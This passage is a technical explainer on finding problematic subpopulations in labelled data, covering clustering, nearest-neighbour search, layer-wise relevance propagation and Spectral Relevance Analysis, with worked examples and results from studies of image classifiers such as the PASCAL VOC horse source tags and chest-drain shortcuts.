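# Clustering and nearest-neighbour search for finding problematic subpopulations in labelled data

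## What a problematic subpopulation is and what the search works with

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "car" for a photograph. Developers train it on a labelled dataset, in which each example comes with the label it should receive, and then judge it by its accuracy, the share of examples outside the training set that it labels correctly. A subpopulation is a group of examples in the dataset that share some real property, such as photographs from one website or X-rays of patients already under treatment. It is problematic when the classifier fails on it, or succeeds on it for a bad reason, while the average accuracy over all examples stays high.

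If the data records the property that defines a problematic subpopulation, finding it only requires splitting the test set by that property and comparing the parts. Early methods relied on such records, according to *BehaviorBox* (2025), a study of language models. They work only if the data contains the right categories, which it often does not. For example, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) points out that a single label such as "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, and central and peripheral ones, with nothing in the dataset to tell them apart. Similarly, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) reports that the failures that matter to clinicians do not always match the columns a developer has.

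### Wrong answers, artefacts and wrong labels

The simplest kind of problematic subpopulation is a group that the classifier often gets wrong. Suppose a classifier is 96% accurate on 950 of 1,000 test images and 40% accurate on the other 50. It gets 912 + 20 = 932 images right, and few people would look further into an overall accuracy of 93.2%. Even if it got all 50 images in the small group wrong, it would still score 91.2%. In general, a group that makes up a share p of the data and has accuracy g points below the rest lowers the average by p × g, here 0.05 × 56 = 2.8 points. But the small group accounts for 30 of the 68 errors, so 5% of the images produce 44% of the errors. Methods that start from errors exploit this concentration.

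A problematic subpopulation can be hard to spot by eye. *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, gives the example of a standard image network that looks for cars in 50,000 photographs. It makes 155 mistakes, and scrolling through them is slow and reveals no clear pattern. Their method, Domino, returned a slice (a group that a method proposes) of photographs taken from inside cars, and the network had missed the car in most of them.

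A group can also be problematic because the classifier gets it right by relying on an artefact. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found such a group in PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-used image benchmark. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a source tag, a small line of text that a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image classifier, had learned to rely on. Its average precision on horses, which measures how well it ranks horse pictures above others, was 80.45%, against 81.60% for a neural network that relied on the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse after the researchers cut the tag out of a horse picture, and it classified a picture of a sports car as a horse after they pasted the tag onto it.

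The model correctly predicts "horse" for the tagged pictures, so a method that ranks groups by error rate will put this group near the bottom of its list. More test data from the same source does not help, because the tag appears as often in the test images as in the training images. The errors occur only when the tag is missing, for instance in photographs from another archive, or when it appears in a picture of something else. A search for such a group therefore needs evidence about what each prediction is based on.

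Some artefacts do lead to errors on the cases that lack them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a large public set of chest X-rays. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. The classifier's AUC (a measure of how well its scores separate sick from healthy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. An error-led search can find the untreated patients, who are in the most danger. Lapuschkin and colleagues also saw a gap once they knew to split the horses by tag, with the Fisher vector classifier recovering considerably more of the tagged ones. But four fifths of the horses have no tag, and hardly anyone would recognise them as a group.

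Some subpopulations are problematic because their labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets are wrong on average, with about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection. They describe the noise as mainly systematic mislabelling. Such errors distort a classifier's score by penalising correct answers and rewarding it for learning the labellers' mistakes. In a set of bone and joint X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease were correctly labelled "abnormal". The AUC on that subclass was 0.76, against 0.91 overall, though the disease's subtle visual signs also contributed to the gap. When labels need correcting, it would be a mistake to retrain the classifier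 first.

### The formal statement

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give the search a precise form under the name slice discovery. The inputs are a trained classifier h and a labelled dataset of pairs (x, y), where x is the example and y its label. Let S equal 1 for members of a subpopulation and 0 for everything else. The classifier underperforms on the subpopulation if

accuracy of h where S = 1 < accuracy of h where S = 0, minus ε

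for a margin ε that the user picks. In their experiments with trained classifiers it was 10 percentage points, so the group of 50 above qualifies easily (40 < 96 − 10). The method returns a set of slicing functions ψ, each of which maps a pair (x, y) to 1 or 0 and so marks out one slice. The output succeeds if, for every underperforming subpopulation, at least one slicing function satisfies

P(S = 1 | ψ(x, y) = 1) > β.

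More than a share β of the slice must belong to the subpopulation. This condition requires purity but not coverage, so a slice that holds ten of the 50 images and nothing else passes.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different condition. The average loss (a numerical penalty for bad predictions) must be ε higher inside the slice than over the whole population, and the slice should be as coherent as possible. Because the definition uses a loss, it also fits tasks such as object detection.

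Neither version covers the tagged horses, because the inequality is reversed for them. Both cover wrong labels, since accuracy and loss depend on the given label. The formulas do not distinguish a wrong answer from a wrong label, though, so a person has to look at the examples.

### Descriptions, distances and clusters

To compare examples, a method needs each one as a list of numbers. This list can be the example's representation, which a model computes in one of its layers and which mostly reflects what the example looks like. It can also be an attribution map, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to one prediction. Lapuschkin and colleagues compute this map by passing the classifier's output backwards, layer by layer, so that the pixel scores add up to the output.

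The four images below are invented, and the lists are far shorter than real ones. The attribution map has three entries, for the horse, its surroundings and the lower corner. The output for "horse" is 1.0 for all four images.

| Image | Content | Representation | Attribution map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | meadow, tag | (4, 1) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) |
| B | meadow, no tag | (4, 2) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| C | show arena, tag | (1, 5) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) |
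| D | meadow, no tag, high contrast | (8, 2) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) |

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. It is √(0² + 1²) = 1 between the representations of A and B, and √(3² + 4²) = 5 between those of A and C. The order reverses for the attribution maps, where A and C are 0.14 apart and A and B are 0.88 apart, even though A and B are similar pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw the same mismatch in the real data. The horse images grouped by scene and colour, while the Fisher vector classifier's attribution maps formed two clusters of tagged pictures, one in portrait and one in landscape format.

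Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it ignores their length. D is twice A, so the cosine distance between them is 0, although the Euclidean distance is 4.1. The cosine distance between A and B is 0.02. The nearest neighbour of A is therefore B under Euclidean distance and D under cosine distance. Cosine distance makes sense when length reflects something irrelevant, such as contrast in this example. In attribution maps whose scores sum to the output, length carries some information about the strength of the prediction, which cosine distance discards.

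Nearest-neighbour search takes one example and returns the k closest to it, while clustering divides the whole dataset into groups. The simplest clustering algorithm, k-means, places k centres, assigns each example to the closest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats until nothing changes. With k = 2 on the attribution maps, starting from A and B, it puts the tagged images A and C in one cluster and B and D in the other. On the representations, the result depends on which examples the centres start from. Starting from A and C, k-means ends with C alone in a cluster, and the squared distances to the centres sum to 11.3. Starting from A and D, it ends with D alone and a higher sum of 14.7, because no single reassignment step improves the result. The usual remedy is to run k-means from many starts and keep the result with the lowest sum.

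The grouping with the lowest sum may not be the one the user wants. *Unsupervised learning*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library scikit-learn, warns that k-means is not guaranteed to recover the true groups and that choosing the number of clusters is hard. That choice is still a problem for newer methods, and *CB-SLICE* (2026) observes that researchers often set the number of slices by rule of thumb. K-means is especially likely to miss small groups, because splitting a large, spread-out cluster usually reduces the sum more than isolating 50 unusual images does.

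Real representations have hundreds or thousands of entries, and distances become less informative in so many dimensions. Google's *Advantages and disadvantages of k-means* recommends reducing the dimensions first, for example with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most and keeps only those. PCA may discard a direction that distinguishes a rare group, because a property that shifts 5% of the examples by a distance d along one direction adds only about 0.05 × d² to the variance there. t-SNE and UMAP are instead designed to keep neighbours together. On photographs of blond people, Yu and colleagues found much clearer clusters with these two than with PCA. They are good for mapping a dataset, but the gaps on the map are not reliable distances.

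Clustering cannot recover a property that the description has lost. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises this problem for classifiers' own representations, because training pushes a network to ignore nuisance variables, and a nuisance variable may cause the failure. Eyuboglu and colleagues found results consistent with this when they compared the classifier's own representation of natural images with those of two large pretrained models, CLIP (which learned from images with captions) and BiT. Both pretrained models beat it by nearly 15 percentage points in precision at 10, the share of a slice's ten top-ranked examples that belong to the true subpopulation. The gap between CLIP and the classifier's own representation was much smaller where the failure came from a correlation like that between drains and pneumothorax, presumably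 because a classifier that uses the drain has to represent it.

### Training data or held-out data

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained standard networks on three datasets with known groups. In one of them, Waterbirds, the images are birds pasted onto backgrounds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

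| Dataset | Task | Average accuracy, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 82.5% | 99.9% | 65.7% |

An error-led search of the Waterbirds training set would have found no errors to use, because the network fit every example. Errors usually appear only in held-out data, which is why Yu and colleagues require a validation set. But when Sagawa and colleagues heavily penalised large weights, the network could no longer fit every example, and accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell to 35.7% in training as well.

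The search for artefacts, by contrast, does not need errors. The training data are the natural place to look, because the classifier learned the artefact from them and a developer can remove it from them. Held-out data also work if they come from the same source. For example, Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the attribution maps of the test images.

Either part can contain wrong labels, and in the training data the classifier's agreement with a label is not evidence that the label is correct. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports networks that fitted their training images perfectly at every level of label corruption, up to entirely random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as a puzzle for theory. In practice, each label can be checked against the prediction of a model that has not seen it. This involves splitting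 the data into subsets, training on all but one, predicting the labels of the one left out, and repeating until every subset has been left out once. Northcutt and colleagues ranked examples by the probability of the given label minus that of the most probable alternative, and sent the lowest-scoring ones to human reviewers, who confirmed 51% of them as errors on average. Some of the rest were correctly labelled but unusual, such as an aeroplane seen from its own cockpit, and an example like this may be the first sign of a rare subpopulation.

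### The order of work

The analyst first describes each example numerically, then either groups the examples or searches for the nearest neighbours of one of them. The next steps are to rank the results, inspect the top of the list, and test the findings on data not used in the search. This test is needed because anyone who looks at enough groups will find one that looks bad by chance.

The searches differ mainly in the description and the ranking. For artefacts, the analyst clusters attribution maps, usually by spectral clustering, which follows links between neighbours, and looks at clusters that stand apart, whatever their accuracy. For wrong answers, the direct method is error-aware clustering of held-out representations, but if a class seems to contain several distinct kinds of example, it is simpler to cluster that class alone and compare error rates. For wrong labels, out-of-sample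 disagreement gives the ranking, and the neighbours of a confirmed mistake are worth checking because labellers tend to repeat their mistakes. Nearest-neighbour search also suits the common case where someone has noticed a single strange prediction and wants to know whether there are more like it. The results depend on the description, since searching with representations finds similar pictures, while searching with attribution maps finds predictions that rest on similar evidence.

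## Finding predictions that rest on an artefact by clustering explanations

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) is the best-known method for finding artefacts through the evidence behind each prediction. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in the same work that exposed the horse pictures with the source tag. SpRAy computes an attribution map for every image in a class and clusters the maps, so two images land in the same cluster if similar parts of them supported the prediction. A person then looks at each cluster and judges whether that evidence is relevant to the label.

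### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The attribution maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the backward pass from the classifier's output for one class, such as the score for "horse", to the pixels. A neural network is a stack of layers, and each unit in a layer adds up contributions from the units below it. Write z_ij for the contribution of unit i to unit j in the layer above, typically the activation of i multiplied by the weight of the connection. If unit j holds relevance R_j, then unit i receives

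R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) × R_j.

Each unit's relevance is divided among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to that unit. Suppose the output is 1.0, and the two units just below it have relevance 0.6 and 0.4. Two pixels contribute 3 and 1 to the first unit, and 1 and 1 to the second. The first pixel then receives 0.6 × 3/4 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.65, and the second receives 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.35.

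The two scores again add up to 1.0. LRP has this conservation property because the fractions for each unit j sum to one, so no layer gains or loses relevance, and the pixel scores sum to the output f(x). Sensitivity analysis, an older technique, instead measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly.

Contributions can be negative, so the sum in the denominator may come close to zero and make the scores very large. Researchers therefore modify the rule. Lapuschkin and colleagues weighted positive and negative contributions separately for their neural network, and stabilised the division with a small constant for the Fisher vector classifier. An attribution map therefore depends on the chosen rule as well as on the classifier.

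### From maps to groups

Lapuschkin and colleagues then shrank each map to 20 × 20 cells by adding up the scores inside each cell, which speeds up the clustering and makes it less sensitive to shifts of a few pixels. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave much the same groups. The smaller maps still record position, which is probably why the tagged horse pictures formed one cluster for portrait format and another for landscape.

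SpRAy then builds a graph in which each map is a node with links to its nearest neighbours. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a version with Gaussian weights. If map h_j is among the k nearest neighbours of map h_i, the link between them has the weight

s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²),

and otherwise the weight is 0. The parameter σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. In the invented example from the previous section, the squared distance between the maps of the two tagged images A and C is 0.02, and between A and the untagged image B it is 0.78. With σ = 0.3 the weights are 0.89 and 0.01, so A has a strong link to C and almost none to B. With σ = 2 both weights exceed 0.9 and the difference between tagged and untagged images all but disappears. Lapuschkin and colleagues used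 a simpler graph for their own experiments, with weight 1 for neighbours and 0 for everything else, and set k to the logarithm of the number of images.

The choice of k also limits how small a group can be. If k is 6, each member of a group of five has only four possible neighbours inside the group, so at least two of its links lead outside, however unusual its map is. Gaussian weights weaken those links but do not remove them.

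The groups come from the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the nodes hang together:

L = I − D⁻¹S.

Here S is the table of weights, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the total weight of each image's links. An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one per image, that is only rescaled when multiplied by L, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If the eigenvalue is close to zero, any two images with a strong link have nearly the same number, and the values change only between groups. The number of eigenvalues that are exactly zero equals the number of groups with no links between them.

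Suppose six images form two groups of three, with maps that are identical within a group and far apart between groups. Every weight within a group is exp(0) = 1, every weight between groups is 0, and a map has no link to itself, so the total weight at each node is 2. Each group's block of L has 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else. Multiplying this block by (1, 1, 1) gives 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 in every position, so one eigenvalue is 0. Multiplying it by (1, −1, 0) gives (1.5, −1.5, 0), and multiplying it by (1, 0, −1) gives (1.5, 0, −1.5), so the other two eigenvalues are 1.5. The eigenvalues for all six images together are therefore 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5.

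The jump after the second value is the eigengap, and its position gives the number of groups. Real groups usually have some links between them, which makes the gap less clear. If every map in one group is linked to every map in the other with the same weight, the toy case changes as follows.

| Weight between the groups | Eigenvalues | Largest gap | Groups indicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, then 1.5 four times | after the second | 2 |
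| 0.1 | 0, 0.26, then 1.43 four times | after the second | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.86, then 1.29 four times | after the first | 1 |

After choosing the number of groups, the analyst uses the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as the columns of a new table. Each image's row in this table is a short list of numbers called its spectral embedding. In the toy case with no links between the groups, the rows are (1, 0) for the first three images and (0, 1) for the others, so k-means separates them easily. Delzer and Bender suggest that this extra step helps because k-means on the original maps is suited to compact, rounded clusters, whereas spectral clustering can follow a chain of neighbours through a cluster of any shape. Many analysts also plot the result with t-SNE or UMAP before they inspect the images.

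### Horses, boats and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues ran SpRAy on each of the 20 classes in the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set, for both the Fisher vector classifier and the neural network. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and fourth values. The four groups they found correspond to four ways of recognising a horse picture: by the horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding tournament equipment, by a source tag in a portrait-format picture, and by a source tag in a landscape-format picture. The network's maps and the raw pictures had their largest gap after the first eigenvalue, so there was no sign of a separate tagged group in either.

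The eigenvalues also helped to decide which classes to inspect. A low second eigenvalue means that the maps form nearly separate groups, and for the Fisher vector classifier "horse" had the lowest and "boat" the second lowest. The classifier's "boat" predictions depended on the water in the lower part of the image. Boats that interrupted the water often counted as evidence against the label, and the classifier labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

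The neural network had passed the horse test but had a different fault in the class "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues missed it when they checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, but SpRAy isolated a small cluster of images in which the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had extended each picture by copying its border pixels outwards. In pictures of aeroplanes in flight, this added bands of plain blue, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane.

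To check this, they made the images square in five other ways: reflecting the picture at its edge, cropping it, and padding it with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. The average "aeroplane" score on the aeroplane pictures fell with all five, most with random noise and least with sky blue. When they padded pictures of other things with a suitable plain colour, the "aeroplane" score rose. Because the network still relied mainly on the aeroplane itself, the padding only shifted a score that was usually right anyway, and accuracy on the benchmark would hardly have revealed the effect.

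Both classifiers recovered more of the horses in pictures with a hurdle, but attribution maps showed that only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdle as evidence. A simple comparison of groups would have suggested that both did. The network's maps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees and left the hurdle dark. Photographers tend to catch a jumping horse from the front, in a tall, narrow pose that the network recognises easily.

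### Ranking a thousand classes

Reading eigenvalues by eye works for 20 classes but is impractical for the 1,000 in ImageNet. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) replaces this step with a score that ranks classes by how cleanly their attribution maps separate into clusters. The method clusters the spectral embedding of each class in several ways and applies Fisher discriminant analysis, which finds directions along which the cluster means are far apart relative to the spread within each cluster. The score τ of a class is the average separability over all the clusterings.

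In one dimension, the score is the ratio of the spread between clusters to the spread within them. Suppose four images have the embedding values 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1, and the first two form one cluster and the last two another. The cluster means are 0.05 and 1.05 and the overall mean is 0.55, so the squared distances of the cluster means from the overall mean add up to 0.5. The squared distances of the images from their own cluster means add up to 0.01, so the ratio is 50. If the values are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, split the same way, the ratio is 0.18 / 0.16 = 1.1. Each cluster mean counts once, whatever the size of the cluster, so a small group far from the rest can raise the score considerably.

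The researchers first tried the score on handwritten digits, where they could control the artefact. They made ten datasets, coloured about 20% of the images of one digit in each, and trained a network on each dataset. To test whether a network had learned the colour, they coloured every validation image and measured how far accuracy fell. The score was high for the digits 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. For all of these except 1, accuracy on the coloured images was below 30%, so the network had learned to read the colour as the digit. The score clearly missed the artefact for the digit 8, where the network often classified coloured digits as 8 but the score was close to zero and the spectral embedding showed no sign of a problem.

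On ImageNet, they scored all 1,000 classes for VGG16, a standard image network, and checked by hand the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring and 63 chosen at random. Within the top 20, a higher score was a good indicator of a suspected artefact. Within the other two sets, where artefacts were rare, the ranking was little better than chance. They relied on their own judgement of what belongs to a class, so the result shows that the score agrees with informed inspection, but does not prove that each artefact changed predictions.

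The patterns they found in the top classes were often easy to recognise. A cluster of "garbage truck" images shared a watermark, and "carton" had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the centre and one in Latin letters in the corner. In "stole", one cluster showed shawls on mannequins, and the relevance lay on the mannequins' heads. "Laptop" scored highly because it contained many near-copies of one product image, which is a problem with the dataset even if the classifier handles it well. The researchers also examined face photographs from Adience and skin-lesion images from ISIC 2019.

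Their other extension was to stop LRP before it reaches the pixels and cluster the relevance of units in an inner layer. A convolutional network organises these units into channels, each responding to one kind of pattern anywhere in the image. The clusters for "laptop" and "mountain bike" separated best at the input, and the images in the leading "mountain bike" cluster had a distinctive grey border and a watermark. The clusters for "swimming trunks" separated best at the fourth layer. To find which images produced a high score, the researchers removed one cluster at a time and measured how far the score dropped.

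One of their experiments supports using attributions instead of ordinary representations. They put a small patch on 25% of the aeroplane images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and looked for outliers in the trained network's hidden activations. The technique had perfectly detected a planted trigger when the images containing it were mislabelled, but with correct labels its AUC was barely above 0.5. The network can still classify a patched aeroplane as an aeroplane, so the image's representation need not stand out. They did not run SpRAy on the same images, so the experiment shows a weakness of one alternative but not how much better attributions would have done.

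### Failures only, and artefacts in every image

HUDD, a method by Fahmy and colleagues, clusters only the heatmaps of images that the classifier got wrong. This is useful for a developer who has many errors and wants to know how many different causes they have. However, the analysis leaves out correctly classified images, such as the tagged horses.

A different difficulty arises when an artefact affects the whole dataset. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl et al., 2025) studied networks that distinguish brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of healthy people. The study used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy controls of similar age and sex, and kept all scans of one person in the same part of the data. Many such studies first apply skull-stripping, which deletes everything outside the brain.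 The researchers suspected that the networks were using the sharp outline it leaves as a cue.

They trained the same network on scans with and without skull-stripping. They also trained it on black-and-white versions of both, which were made at three brightness thresholds and lack the contrast between grey and white matter. They ran 30 training sessions for each of the eight versions.

| Version of the scans | Accuracy without skull-stripping | Accuracy with skull-stripping |
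|---|---|---|
| Full grey scale | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, highest threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

On skull-stripped images, removing the grey-matter texture barely reduced the network's performance, so the network can hardly have needed that texture. The average heatmaps also showed much of the relevance on the contour of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that skull-stripping had created a shortcut.

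There is strong evidence that the networks used shape, but weaker evidence that the shape is an artefact. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and a contour can carry real information about that shrinkage. Skull-stripping may also have helped simply by removing irrelevant tissue. Telling these explanations apart would require changing the contour without changing the brain's volume. The researchers also applied spectral clustering to the heatmaps, but their main evidence is the average heatmaps and the retrained networks. That makes sense, because every stripped scan has the outline, and clustering can only separate images that differ. For an artefact of this kind, an analyst may learn more from a few ordinary heatmaps than from SpRAy.

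### A test with very rare groups

In the horse pictures and the coloured digits, the artefact appeared in about a fifth of a class. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on groups a tenth of that size. They built datasets from four sources, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the "symmetric" version of each, 98% of one class lacks the artefact and 98% of the other has it, so each class contains a rare group of 8 training images and 2 validation images. In the "asymmetric" version, one class has a rare group of this size, and the artefact appears in half of the other class. A fifth dataset, Follicles, consists of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles with a natural imbalance, in which size correlates with the stage of development.

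The classifiers depended heavily on these artefacts, so SpRAy had a strong effect to find. In symmetric Squares, the task is to tell whether a small square is dark or bright, and the artefact is the brightness of the background. The classifier reached 97.5% accuracy on the validation images, but only 51.1% on a test set with equal groups and 1.8% in the worst group.

The table gives the results for the rare groups, counting training and validation images together. The last column is calculated from the accuracies Delzer and Bender report. Where there are two numbers, there is one for each class.

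| Dataset and artefact | Version | True size | Size of SpRAy's group | Correct members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares: background brightness | symmetric | 10 and 10 | 10 and 11 | 10 and 9 |
| | asymmetric | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling faces: opacity of a watermark | symmetric | 10 and 10 | 30 and 12 | 6 and 7 |
| | asymmetric | 10 | no usable result | – |
| Blond hair: gender | symmetric | 10 and 10 | no usable result | – |
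| | asymmetric | 10 | no usable result | – |
| Camelyon17, tumours in tissue: colour cast of the hospital | symmetric | 10 and 10 | none and 11 | none and 8 |
| | asymmetric | 10 | 11 | 9 |

On Follicles, SpRAy's four groups were between 63% and 97% correct. Only Squares gave consistently accurate groups. The watermark result is surprising because a source tag had been the main example in 2019. Delzer and Bender point out that their watermark appears in every image and varies continuously in opacity, while a source tag is either present or absent.

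They also blame the tiny groups, but rarity cannot be the whole explanation. In asymmetric Camelyon17, SpRAy found nine of the ten rare tumour images. In the healthy class of the same dataset, each hospital contributed 250 images, yet only 71% and 65% of the images in SpRAy's two groups belonged there. The asymmetric blond dataset had 250 men and 250 women in the class without blond hair, and SpRAy still produced no usable result. For SpRAy to work, the artefact has to produce attribution maps that are similar within a group and differ between groups. Gender apparently did not produce such maps, as a network may infer it from beards, make-up, hairstyles and the shape of the chin.

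#### The tuning behind the results

Even these figures took a lot of work. Delzer and Bender varied the layer, the number of eigenvectors and the preprocessing, and tried four automatic clustering algorithms on the spectral embeddings. The algorithms almost never gave usable groups, although DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, occasionally did. For the reported results, they plotted the embeddings with t-SNE and UMAP and outlined the clusters by hand in ViRelAy, a program for exploring attribution maps. UMAP separated groups more sharply than t-SNE but tended to break the majority into several pieces, which could mislead someone who does not know how many groups to expect.

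The choice of layer mattered most. For Squares, attributions from layer 6 separated bright from dark backgrounds better than those from the penultimate layer, while for the other datasets, layers near the end of the network usually worked best. How clear a heatmap looked did not predict how well it clustered, since some readable heatmaps of faces clustered badly and some poor-looking ones from Squares clustered very well.

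The most serious limitation of Delzer and Bender's successes is that they knew throughout which artefact they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge would reach the same groups. With enough settings to try, an analyst who knows the artefact can keep adjusting them until the picture matches it, but without that knowledge would have no reason to stop at the right picture.

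Some of the failures look better if the goal is to discover unknown artefacts. In symmetric Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped healthy images with a black bar across part of the picture, which happened to appear only in that class. In the blond dataset, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender count both as distractions because they were testing for one designated artefact and had no labels for studying any other. A developer would still want to know about the black bar, although it remains open whether the classifier relied on it.

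Noticing an artefact is also easier than labelling every image by it. In the smiling dataset, individual heatmaps clearly highlight the watermark, so an analyst would have noticed the problem after viewing a handful of them. SpRAy failed at the labelling, which meant sorting 1,000 images by the opacity of the watermark. An analyst who knows about the artefact could realistically sort that many by hand.

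#### Repair with SpRAy's labels

Most repair methods require labels for which images have the artefact, so good labels matter. Delzer and Bender applied four such methods to each classifier, first with the true labels and then with SpRAy's. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers from every group. Group DRO trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups where its loss is high. P-ClArC, from Anders and colleagues, estimates the direction in a layer that corresponds to the artefact and removes the differences along it. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.

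A fifth method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), needs no group labels. It alters each image until the classifier's prediction changes, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data.

The table gives the percentage accuracy averaged over the four groups for the five datasets with usable SpRAy labels. The first number in each pair comes from true labels and the second from SpRAy labels.

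| Dataset | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
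| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

Averaged over these datasets and the four methods that use labels, repair gained 10.6 points with true labels and 7.8 with SpRAy's, or about three quarters as much. SpRAy failed on the other four datasets, so there were no SpRAy labels to use for repair.

Individual differences in the table are not very reliable. In five of the 20 comparisons, SpRAy's labels gave a better result than the true ones, which is unlikely to be due to the labels themselves. RR-ClArC scored 7.2 points higher on symmetric Squares with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones, even though the two sets of labels were almost identical. Delzer and Bender attribute such differences to the validation sets, most of which contain only two images from each rare group. They chose the settings for each method by its accuracy on these sets, so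 a single image could change a rare group's accuracy by 50 points.

CFKD did best on four of the five datasets when the other methods had SpRAy's labels, but it had help from a second network. Delzer and Bender had trained this network on data without the artefact's correlation, so that it could act as CFKD's teacher in place of a human expert. A developer without such data would need a person to judge the altered images. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images that the classifier had usually already fitted perfectly.

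### Artefacts that nobody suspects

The last step of SpRAy requires a person to recognise what the images in a cluster have in common. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) objected that explanations can miss an artefact nobody suspects. A heatmap shows where the evidence lies, but not which property of those pixels mattered. If a classifier relies on a slight blur, the relevance may fall on the edges of the object, and the map can look just like one from a sound classifier. An analyst who already suspects the blur can test for it by sharpening the images, but the map alone would not reveal it.

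Watermarks and tags are easy to find because they appear in a fixed location and look out of place. They also make up a large share of the published successes, so those results probably overstate how well the method works. The best counterexample is the padding behind the "aeroplane" predictions, which SpRAy found although nobody suspected it, but the padding also had a fixed location. The coloured digit 8 shows that SpRAy can miss an artefact even when the network has learned it and the researchers know exactly what it is.

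Using attributions from inner layers partly addresses the objection. The colour and texture of a tissue sample, for example, occupy the same pixels and so overlap in a heatmap, but they may activate different channels. Clustering by channel can then separate them. In Squares, the background fills most of the image, but clustering at layer 6 still gave almost perfect groups.

They still require interpretation, though. The analyst cannot inspect a channel's relevance the way they would a heatmap, so they have to go back to the images in the cluster and guess what those images share. If the shared property is hard to see, the cluster will look arbitrary and the analyst may not report it. It is also unclear which layer to use when the answer is unknown. The analyst could take the one with the highest separability score, but Anders and colleagues warn that things other than an artefact can cause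 a high score.

The attributions may also not be faithful to the model. Anders and colleagues cite work in which researchers altered a model to produce arbitrary attribution maps without changing its predictions. This matters most when a model's supplier has something to hide, but it also means that maps showing no artefacts cannot prove that the model doesn't rely on any. Even without tampering, Anders and colleagues caution, a separability score in the lowest 2% does not guarantee that an ImageNet class is free of artefacts. A suspicious cluster is easier to follow up, because the analyst can edit the suspected feature out of the images and see whether the predictions change.

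## Finding hidden subclasses by clustering each class

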